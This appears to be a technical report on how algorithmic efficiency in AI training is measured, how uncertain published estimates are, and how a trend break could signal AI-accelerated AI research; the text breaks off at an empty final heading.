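# Trend breaks in algorithmic efficiency as a sign of automated AI research

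## What algorithmic efficiency is and why a faster rise would matter

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to bring an AI model to a fixed level of capability. Training compute is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations), rather than money or chips. If the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls to a third, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Growth in algorithmic efficiency is called software progress.

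*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, applied the measure to image recognition. Computer scientists had long judged an algorithm by how much work it takes to solve a given problem, but AI researchers mostly reported new performance records, which are hard to compare. Raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99%, for example, is a much greater achievement than raising it from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. The paper therefore held performance fixed at the level of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and counted the operations needed to reach it. By 2019, matching AlexNet took one forty-fourth of the original compute.

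The measure is now also used to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies. If they are also speeding up research, algorithmic efficiency should be rising faster than it did when people worked without them.

### A curve that moves left

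A graph can plot capability against training compute, with each step to the right multiplying the compute by ten. The models that a developer trains with one recipe, small and large, fall on a line that rises to the right. If somebody finds a better way to filter the training text, every level of capability takes less compute, so the line moves left. The horizontal gap between the old line and the new one is the reduction in compute, and the vertical gap is the same improvement measured as the capability gained when the compute budget stays the same.

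This picture comes from Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Ho calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer because better data may account for most of the improvement. The term "software progress" covers both better algorithms and better data.

The size of the leftward shift is the compute-equivalent gain, a term from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The calculation compares the benchmark scores of two models trained with the same compute C, one with the innovation and one without. C′ is the estimated training compute that the model without the innovation would need to match the other's score, and the gain is C′/C. In the paper's toy example, the improved model does as well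 as an ordinary model with five times the training compute, so the gain is 5.

C′ is hard to estimate because usually nobody has trained the larger old-style model. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and could often give only a lower bound. The estimate also depends on the benchmark. They estimated that further training on a carefully cleaned set of scientific texts gave a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and above 67 on mathematical ones. A gain of 5 on one test therefore does not mean that the innovation is worth five times the compute in general. The two lines on the graph also need not be parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the gain as a function of compute, f(C), because an innovation may save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one.

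Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses 100 units of training compute, and its software is three times as efficient as software from a reference year, it has 300 units of effective compute relative to that year.

Innovations can improve different stages of a model's development. Pre-training is the long and expensive first run, in which the model learns from a huge amount of data. Post-training is what developers do to the model afterwards, such as training it further on selected examples or teaching it to use a web browser. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, as a result of their post-training. Most published rates of software progress mainly reflect pre-training, because developers disclose little about how much compute they use for post-training.

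### Yearly factor, halving time and log growth rate

Suppose reaching a certain level of capability takes 900 units of training compute today, 300 a year from now and 100 the year after. Each year's requirement is a third of the last, so software progress runs at 3x a year.

The log growth rate is the natural logarithm of that factor, ln 3 = 1.10. The halving time is ln 2 divided by the log growth rate, or 0.693 / 1.10 = 0.63 years, which is about 7.6 months. At that pace, the 900 units fall to 450 after 7.6 months and to 300 after 12. Some authors instead give a doubling time for effective compute, which is the same number. If half the compute suffices after a year, then, in the wording of *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), effective compute doubles every 12 months.

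| Yearly factor | Compute still needed after one year | Halving time | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 67% | 20.5 months | 0.41 |
| 2x | 50% | 12 months | 0.69 |
| 3x | 33% | 7.6 months | 1.10 |
| 5x | 20% | 5.2 months | 1.61 |
| 9x | 11% | 3.8 months | 2.20 |
| 10x | 10% | 3.6 months | 2.30 |

A halving time can also be converted into a growth rate. Hernandez and Brown reported a halving every 16 months, which is a log growth rate of 0.52, or 1.7x a year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found a halving roughly every eight months in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which is close to the 3x a year in the example.

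Logarithms are used here because raw units make steady progress look like a slowdown. In the example, the requirement drops by 600 units in the first year and by only 200 in the second, although the proportional gain is the same. In logs, the gain is 1.10 each year, so the series is a straight line whose slope is the rate.

Logarithms also make it easy to convert a change over many years to a yearly rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Dividing ln 700 = 6.55 by seven years gives 0.94 a year, or a yearly factor of about 2.55. Dividing 700 itself by seven would not give the yearly factor, because yearly gains multiply.

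Logs are most important for detecting an acceleration because they let us compare two rates correctly. If software progress goes from 3x to 9x a year, the yearly factor triples but progress is only twice as fast: the fall from 900 units to 100 takes one year instead of two. The log growth rates are 1.10 and 2.20, and dividing the second by the first gives the slope ratio, here 2. A move from 1.5x to 4.5x also triples the factor, but its slope ratio is 3.7, while a move from 10x to 30x has a slope ratio of only 1.5. Comparing yearly factors directly therefore gives the wrong speedup, with an error that depends on the starting rate. From here on, this report uses logs to compare rates.

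Growth in research inputs can also be measured in log points. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, cites growth in OpenAI's staff of 0.85 log points a year, or about 2.3x, and can then compare growth in efficiency with growth in the number of people working on it.

### Bigger training runs and cheaper chips

Models also improve because developers train them with more compute, which is a separate trend from algorithmic efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute in notable frontier runs has grown around 4.5x a year since 2010, and that software progress is roughly 3x a year. Multiplied together, these make effective compute grow about 13.5x a year. In natural logs, larger runs contribute 1.50 and software contributes 1.10, so software supplies about 42% of the total. A capability score could suddenly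 climb faster only because training runs got larger, so an analyst has to separate out the effect of training compute before drawing conclusions about software.

Counting operations rather than dollars also excludes the effect of cheaper chips, which lower the cost of training without changing the number of operations it takes. Hernandez and Brown cite a public contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to the level of ResNet-50, a well-known network, fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The operations needed to reach that level had fallen by a factor of only 10, and over a longer period. The drop in cost reflects better algorithms, but also faster chips, lower prices for rented computing and fuller use of each chip.

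Inference efficiency concerns the compute needed to run a finished model rather than train it, and it improves at its own rate. That rate is easy to confuse with the rate for training because the numbers are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but warns against reading them as agreement because the first two concern training and the last concerns the cost of running models, with the fall in hardware prices divided out.

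### How better software could speed up its own improvement

When a developer improves its software, it can use the chips it already has to train a more capable model, or to run more copies of a model as capable as its last one. If those models then do part of the research, by writing code, running experiments and proposing what to try next, they can help improve the software further. The next round of research then starts with more capable models or more copies of them.

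AI can also help design better chips, but that loop is slow because factories and data centres take years to build. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a better model can be used to develop its successor almost at once.

Feedback loops of this kind are common. Better computer chips have long run better tools for designing chips, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably feed back into their own development somewhere. AI might differ in how much of the work on its successor it does itself. Even if it does a large share, an intelligence explosion might not follow, although the mathematician I. J. Good held in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one on. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, there need not be an explosion because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI adds to the effort of finding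 them. Chan and colleagues name other limits: experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a long training run takes months however clever its designers are.

A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research can raise the rate of progress once without making it keep rising. If the yearly factor went from 3x to 5x and stayed there, AI might well be the cause, but the log growth rate would have risen only once, from 1.10 to 1.61. In self-sustaining acceleration, the factor would keep rising, to 5x, then 8x, then higher, without additional people or chips.

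### Direct in its object, indirect as evidence

Algorithmic efficiency attracts attention because a feedback loop in AI research would affect it first. Capability scores also depend on training compute, and economic effects come later and depend on how quickly firms adopt the technology. Figures on AI use inside companies measure activity, not research progress. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But if writing code was never what held research back, the pace of discovery could have stayed much the same. Chan and colleagues therefore list efficiency improvements among the things governments should ask companies to report, to help detect the start of an intelligence explosion.

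Nobody measures algorithmic efficiency directly. Outside analysts infer its rate of growth from the training compute, capability and release date of many models. But developers often don't disclose the compute, and benchmarks saturate, meaning that models reach the top scores and the test no longer separates them. Cunningham and colleagues count the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns in the subject, and note that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain.

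Even when researchers retrain models under controlled conditions, the efficiency they measure can depend on their choices. Hernandez and Brown retrained small networks using public code and found that smoothing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much a network adjusts at each training step, often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Their headline figure would have been 30 rather than 44 if the original AlexNet run had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, with almost no loss of accuracy. Outsiders cannot retrain frontier models to make even this kind of measurement.

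A faster rise in algorithmic efficiency would not by itself show that AI had automated the research, because more researchers or more computing power for experiments could also cause it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. That is fair with regard to the cause, but the effect would be easier to see from outside. If efficiency were growing much faster, cheap models would match the previous year's expensive ones sooner than they used to, whether people or AI had done the research.

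Judging whether AI has begun to accelerate its own development thus comes down to a sequence of tasks, each resting on the ones before it:

1. Estimate the rate of software progress, together with the error on the estimate.
2. Find a trend break, a date after which the log growth rate is higher by more than that error could explain. One brilliant idea can raise the level of efficiency overnight and leave the slope as it was, and a jump of that sort does not count.
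3. Rule out other causes, among them added researchers, added experiment compute and larger training runs that draw more out of old ideas.
4. Trace the gain to AI, by working out which part of the faster rate would disappear if AI systems did no research.
5. Decide whether the acceleration sustains itself, so that growth would keep speeding up with human labour and computing power held fixed.

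## How the yearly gain is estimated, and how uncertain each estimate is

Published rates of software progress are very uncertain. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected estimates for pre-training with error bars that run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. He thinks the range is this wide mainly because few models have both a known training compute and a capability score that stays useful for long.

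Analysts usually infer software progress from the improvement that extra compute cannot explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the way economists infer productivity from the growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. Any error in the compute figures, or in the assumed effect of compute on capability, therefore ends up in the estimate of software progress.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

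Published rates also measure two different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. If one developer sets a record with 900 units of training compute and another matches it a year later with 45, the compute needed has fallen twentyfold. Analysts can measure this from existing models. Frontier progress concerns the best models, and depends on how much compute last year's methods would have needed to reach this year's record. Analysts have to extrapolate that amount, because nobody trains giant models with outdated methods.

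Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because later developers know the target is reachable and can train a small model on the answers of the large one that reached it first, a technique called distillation. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not let a developer exceed that level with the original amount of compute. So in the example, training with 900 units and the new methods might not produce a model as good as one trained with 18,000 units and the old methods.

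*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of the yearly gain ranging from 3x to 60x. The 3x comes from a study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023, and the 60x from a study of catch-up between 2023 and 2025. Catch-up is the relevant rate for that paper's concern, which is how soon a small unmonitored cluster could train a dangerous model. Frontier progress matters more for the pace of research at the leading companies, and it is harder to measure.

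### Retraining networks to a fixed target

Hernandez and Brown avoided most of the missing-data problem by training the models themselves. Their target was AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. To reach it, a network had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They trained later designs from scratch and counted the operations each needed to reach the target, multiplying the operations per image by the number of images per pass through the data and the number of passes.

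The 44-fold saving by 2019 came from a network called EfficientNet-b0, which needed 1/22 as many passes as AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. The earlier GoogleNet needed 1/11 as many passes as AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, so its overall saving was 4.3-fold.

A count of this kind has no statistical interval, because it compares training runs that the researchers carried out. The uncertainty comes from their choices, though the length of the original AlexNet run changes the yearly rate only slightly. The headline gain of 44x over seven years is 1.72x a year, while a shorter AlexNet run gives a gain of 30x, or 1.63x a year.

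The choice of target matters far more. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the pace Hernandez and Brown measured might vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. Old designs can reach an easy target with only a little more compute than newer ones, so the measured saving is small. They might need vastly more compute to reach a hard target, which would make the measured saving very large.

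The estimated gain also depends on the task. Ho and colleagues report that Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 system for English-to-French translation needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system's performance. That is a gain of 3.9x a year, or a log growth rate of 1.37, compared with 0.54 for matching AlexNet's performance.

### Fitting one equation to many models

Statistical fitting removes the need to choose a target. The analyst assumes an equation that links performance to compute and release date, fits it to many models at once, and calculates the halving time from the fitted constants. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this in effect averages over different targets. The method needs a lot of data, and the assumed equation is unlikely to be exactly right.

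Erdil and Besiroglu applied this to image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, building on a dataset of 124 networks. In their equation, a network's effective compute rises with the calendar year and with the logarithm of its actual training compute. The fitted coefficients are 0.159 for each year and 0.154 for each unit of log compute. One year of better software therefore has the same effect as adding 0.159 / 0.154 = 1.03 units of log compute, or using 2.8 times as much compute. At that rate, the compute needed halves about every eight months. The paper's main estimate is a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to a yearly gain of 2.5x, with an interval from 1.4x to 8x.

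Ho and colleagues did the same for language models in 2024. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. A, B, α and β are constants, and a larger β means extra data reduces the loss faster.

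The estimate treats better software as a multiplier on a model's parameter count N and training data D. After t years of progress, a model behaves as if it had N·exp(n·t) parameters and D·exp(d·t) data, where n and d are yearly log growth rates. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at n + d. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

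The team gathered more than 400 models tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, another standard collection of text. About 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023, had the necessary details, and the main analysis used at most three models from any one paper. The researchers compared around 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

The preferred equation gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or a gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.4x). This interval assumes that the equation is right. When the ten versions of the equation that predicted best were pooled, the median fell only slightly, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6x to 256x a year.

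The published interval has since widened. In a recalculation on updated data, the central estimate stayed at 3x a year, but the 95% interval now runs from 1.5x to 64x, which corresponds to halving times of 20.5 months to two months. Parker Whitfill, a researcher who has worked on several of these estimates, found a bug in the code, but Ho reports in the essay for Epoch AI that it did not change the numbers much. Ho's essay also lists a 2025 fit by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which gives 3x a year with an interval of 2x to 40x.

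These intervals are wide mainly because newer models also tend to be bigger, so it is hard to tell from the data whether compute or better software lowered the error. Ho and colleagues also fitted only the models that do not use the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which roughly halved the data. The central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, close to the main result, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that software got worse.

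They also warn that their method cannot give reliable rates over short periods. It estimates an average over many years, which seriously limits its use for detecting a recent change.

### Laboratories with unequal software

The fitted equation makes software quality depend only on the date, so it implies that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any moment. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that this assumption can badly distort the result, because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

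Suppose a laboratory with excellent algorithms can release the best model without a huge dataset, and so does not collect one, while weaker rivals use far more data to keep up. An analyst who cannot see the difference in algorithms will see models with little data doing surprisingly well and conclude that data matters little. Since datasets have also grown over time, the analyst will then mistake improvements that came from more data for software progress, and the estimated rate of software progress will be too high.

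The estimated rate can also be too low. This happens when the companies with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, because the analyst then credits the data with gains that came from the algorithms.

Whitfill estimates the size of the problem by comparing two values of β. Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas the fit to published language models gave about 0.04. The growth rate of effective data, d, equals the yearly fall in the data term of the equation divided by β, so if the true β is nine times the fitted value, the true growth rate is one-ninth of the estimate.

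If the same error affected the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to 6.3 years, and the yearly gain would fall from 2.7x to 1.1x.

Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first-pass estimate. The two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the paper that reported the lower one attributed it to the scale of the models in its dataset. He also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when he gave data and hidden algorithmic quality a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when he set the correlation to −0.5. He cautions that these magnitudes depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

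Ho, whose own work is being criticized, concedes in the essay for Epoch AI that the objection is potentially devastating. It also applies to almost every estimate based on published models, because these estimates rely on compute budgets that developers chose for themselves. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

A constant bias would affect the search for a trend break less than the estimate of the rate. If an analyst overstates the earlier and later log growth rates by the same factor, the slope ratio is still correct. But the bias may change over time. If laboratories with better software used to buy less data than their rivals and then began to buy more, the estimated rate would change even though software was improving at the same pace.

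### Lines through the cheapest models

A simpler procedure measures catch-up directly. The analyst picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through their compute over time. Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks.

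Each level of capability has its own trend line, and the median slope is 16x a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also averaged the slopes in logs, using weights he chose himself, and got 57x, which he rounds to 60x. After considering other studies, he expects about 20x a year, which is lower than the title suggests, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

The individual lines give very different yearly gains. At an index score of 20, eight models released over 28 months give 8.6x a year. At 25, the rate is 210x a year. At 45, six models released within seven months give about 30,000x a year. Slopes like that are weak evidence about research, because they depend on which model happened to reach a score first and how much compute it used.

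xAI's Grok 3 was the first model on the line for capability level 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated fraction of the compute, though nobody had discovered a huge saving in that week. Ho gives an even stranger case in his essay for Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounded for a year, a fivefold monthly saving would be a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

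One critic argued that Scher's result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, a very large model from Meta, because both were widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient software. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x. The critic accepted that the result did not depend mainly on the two models, but still thought the drop was large for removing only two data points. He also still argued that a method whose slopes range from almost nothing to many thousands cannot be reliable.

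That complaint seems right about the exact rate, but it does less to weaken the claim that catch-up is well above 3x a year, which the critic also accepted. Scher forecast that the compute needed for a certain score would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic forecast about 13-fold.

Taking the model with the least training compute at each level also tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated, because they look more efficient than they are. These models then help set the line. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200x because of a couple of wrong compute figures.

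Scher checked his result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose training compute he calculated by hand. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about 11 times less training compute and scored higher, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 46x a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers and produced about seven times as much text on the same benchmarks, so the extra text generated in use offsets part of the saving in training.

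### A capability index with a compute slope

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around the shortage of long-lived tests by combining many tests into one scale. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, rising towards 100% as capability exceeds difficulty and falling towards 0% as it drops below. Two models can then be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

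To separate software from compute, the researchers wrote capability as

C = k · ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained from each unit of log compute, and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from families of models that Meta trained with a single recipe at several sizes, since differences within a family should come from compute alone. The Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.168 × 2.30 = 0.39 to a model's capability, a bit more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

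Once k is known, subtracting the contribution of compute from each model's capability leaves b. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain without better software, a developer would have to raise log compute by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, which means multiplying compute by exp(1.77) = 5.9. A year of software progress is therefore equivalent to using about 6 times as much compute.

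The weak point is k, which rests on 12 models. Each family gives a different answer:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

A lower k raises the result in two ways. If compute adds less capability, software must account for more of the observed improvement, so b rises faster. Each unit of b is also equivalent to more compute, because the old recipe would need a larger training run to match it. Lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 while keeping the rise in b at 0.297 would raise the result from 4.4x to 12x. The faster rise in b accounts for the rest of the gap between the families.

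Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, but found no strong reason to leave it out. The intervals in the table reflect only the error in the trend of b over time. They are calculated as if each family's k were known exactly, although it is estimated from a line fitted to four models.

The researchers then repeated the calculation for the models with the best software (the highest b) at each date, whether or not those models were also the most capable. This gave about 9x a year, with estimates from 3x to 40x. Ho's essay for Epoch AI lists two more results from the same paper. An ordinary regression gave 20x, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x. Directly observing how the compute needed for a fixed capability fell, which resembles Scher's procedure, gave a central estimate of 10x, with a range of 2x to 400x. The team's central estimates from this one collection of benchmark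 scores therefore ranged from 6x to 20x.

All the calculations with k assume that software improvements raise b and do not change k. If new methods also make extra compute more valuable, the yearly gain depends on the size of the training run.

### Falling prices for running models

Prices are public even when training compute is secret, so they can also be used to estimate efficiency gains, though in running models rather than training them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark. This includes the cost of reasoning models' long answers, which a price per word would miss. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell.

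For models that improved on all earlier ones in either price or score, the cost fell by 5.3x a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 11.7x on competition mathematics. Some of that reflects lower profit margins and cheaper hardware. Including only open-weight models reduces the effect of margins, because anyone can download and run them, so competition should keep prices close to costs. This lowers the rates to 4.6x and 4.7x. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, and multiplying by 0.7 to remove that effect leaves 3.2x for science (90% interval 1.5x to 6.8x) and 3.3x for mathematics (1.4x to 7.9x).

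These intervals are among the narrowest in the literature, but the result depends heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just those that set a new best combination of price and score, the hardware-adjusted factor on the science questions was 0.85x, with an interval from 0.4x to 1.7x, so the average open-weight model showed no clear gain in efficiency.

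*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (October 2026) shows a similar split in the energy that open-weight models use per benchmark point on three types of hardware. Across all the models, the fitted yearly changes were factors of 1.07, 1.18 and 1.77, and every 95% interval included no change. Yet the best models used 5 to 32 times less energy per point than the oldest ones. Efficiency can improve quickly among the best models while the typical release does not improve, so researchers have to specify which of the two an estimate tracks.

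### Compute that nobody has counted

Post-training is the largest gap in the data. Most studies that include recent models capture some of its benefits, since the benchmark scores come from finished models, but leave out most of its compute. The few published figures, listed in Ho's essay for Epoch AI, are rough. Anthropic has informally estimated 3x a year, without explanation. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the first reasoning models brought a one-time gain of roughly 10x on science and mathematics benchmarks, which is not a yearly rate.

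Uncounted compute makes software gains look larger than they are. Suppose a model from last year took 900 units of training compute, nearly all of it pre-training, and a new one matches it with 100 units of pre-training plus 100 units of post-training that the developer does not report. The compute needed has fallen 4.5-fold, but an outside analyst will calculate a ninefold drop.

If developers always left out the same share, the estimated growth rate would still be correct. But if the share rises, as it probably has since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, estimated progress speeds up even if real progress does not. This false acceleration would fall in the same years that AI systems began to do a substantial part of the programming.

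The estimated rate will also be too high if developers train models to do well on well-known benchmarks without improving them as much at other work. Ho expects this effect to be modest, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

After reviewing these problems, Ho estimated software progress at around 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, counting all training compute, including post-training. This is a personal judgement, and he admits he might give a different estimate on another day. His case for fast progress is that several methods, each with its own faults, are all consistent with a rate of several times a year.

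He also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Based on how earlier GPT models improved with compute, he estimates a gain of 2x to 5x a year. This method doesn't require a list of the models trained with the least compute or a guess about a secret training run, and its result is near the bottom of his overall range.

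Work from the second half of 2026 has not settled how fast efficiency improves. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI takes the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies and notes that their estimates differ by an order of magnitude. In his model of AI research, learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

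These intervals are so wide that a trend break could go undetected. If the log growth rate doubled, software progress would go from 3x to 9x a year, and most of the intervals below contain both values. The table gives every rate as a yearly factor. The later estimates are often higher, but they cover different stages of training and use different methods, so the table does not show that progress accelerated.

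| Source | Models from | Stage covered | Method | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Training of image classifiers | Fixed target | 1.7x | None; 1.6x if AlexNet had stopped early |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | 2012–2022 | Training of image classifiers | Statistical fit | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, as published | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Statistical fit | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.4x (95%) |
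| The same study, updated data | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Statistical fit | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical fit | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
| MIRI, lines only | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Cheapest models at each level | 16x (median) or 60x (weighted average) | Single levels from 2x to 30,000x |
| MIRI, overall view | Forecast for the following year | Pre-training and post-training | Judgement | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) |
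| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | Up to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Capability index with compute slope | 6x | 1x to 50x (across Llama families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, best software | Up to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Capability index with compute slope | 9x | 3x to 40x (across Llama families) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | 2024–2025 | Running finished models | Prices, adjusted for hardware | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x (90%) |
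| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | 2024–2025 | Running finished models | Prices, adjusted for hardware | 3.3x | 1.4x to 7.9x (90%) |
| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | Rate as of early 2026 | All training, including post-training | Judgement | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

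## What larger training runs and better data add to the measured gain

Ho's central estimate is that software progress runs at 10x a year, which would compound to a factor of a million over six years. In his essay for Epoch AI, he finds that hard to believe, because OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart and their designs look too similar to explain a millionfold saving. He suggests two explanations for the measured gain, better training data and innovations that save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Either could make the measured rate rise even if researchers were not inventing things any faster.

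### Old ideas that save more at scale

A scale-dependent improvement is an innovation whose compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. On a graph of capability against compute, it steepens the line as well as shifting it left. A developer that adopts one will appear to make further software progress each time it trains a larger model, even if it changes nothing else.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for such improvements by training small language models with old and new methods. They wanted to account for the 22,000x gain between 2012 and 2023 that they inferred from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues.

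The researchers began with ablations. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding word order gave a gain of 1.44x, and a newer activation function, which transforms the signals inside the network, gave 1.17x. Changes to the learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05x. None of the innovations they tested reached 4x.

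The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four improvements made since 2017 gives 3.43x, but reversing all four at once reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than in the original. Even with generous allowances from other papers for better datasets and other changes the team did not test, the total gain was about 60x.

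Most of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied the size of the models. These experiments compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11.2 million. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, but the gap between a modern transformer and one with 2017 components hardly changed with scale.

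They derived a second scale-dependent gain mathematically. In 2020, the guidance for developers was to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022, other researchers showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the two rules as roughly equivalent at 10²⁰ FLOP and Chinchilla scaling as around ten times as efficient at the largest scales.

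Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, their figure for the largest training runs of 2025, and got a total gain of 21,400x over the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributed 846x and Chinchilla scaling nearly 10x. Together they account for 91% of the total gain on a log scale. At the smaller scale of 2023, the total was 6,930x, an average of 2.23x a year since 2012. A later revision of the paper raises the two measured gains to 7.9x and 29x, but lowers the total for 2012 to 2023 to 3,360x, or 2.1x a year.

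### Measured progress with no new ideas

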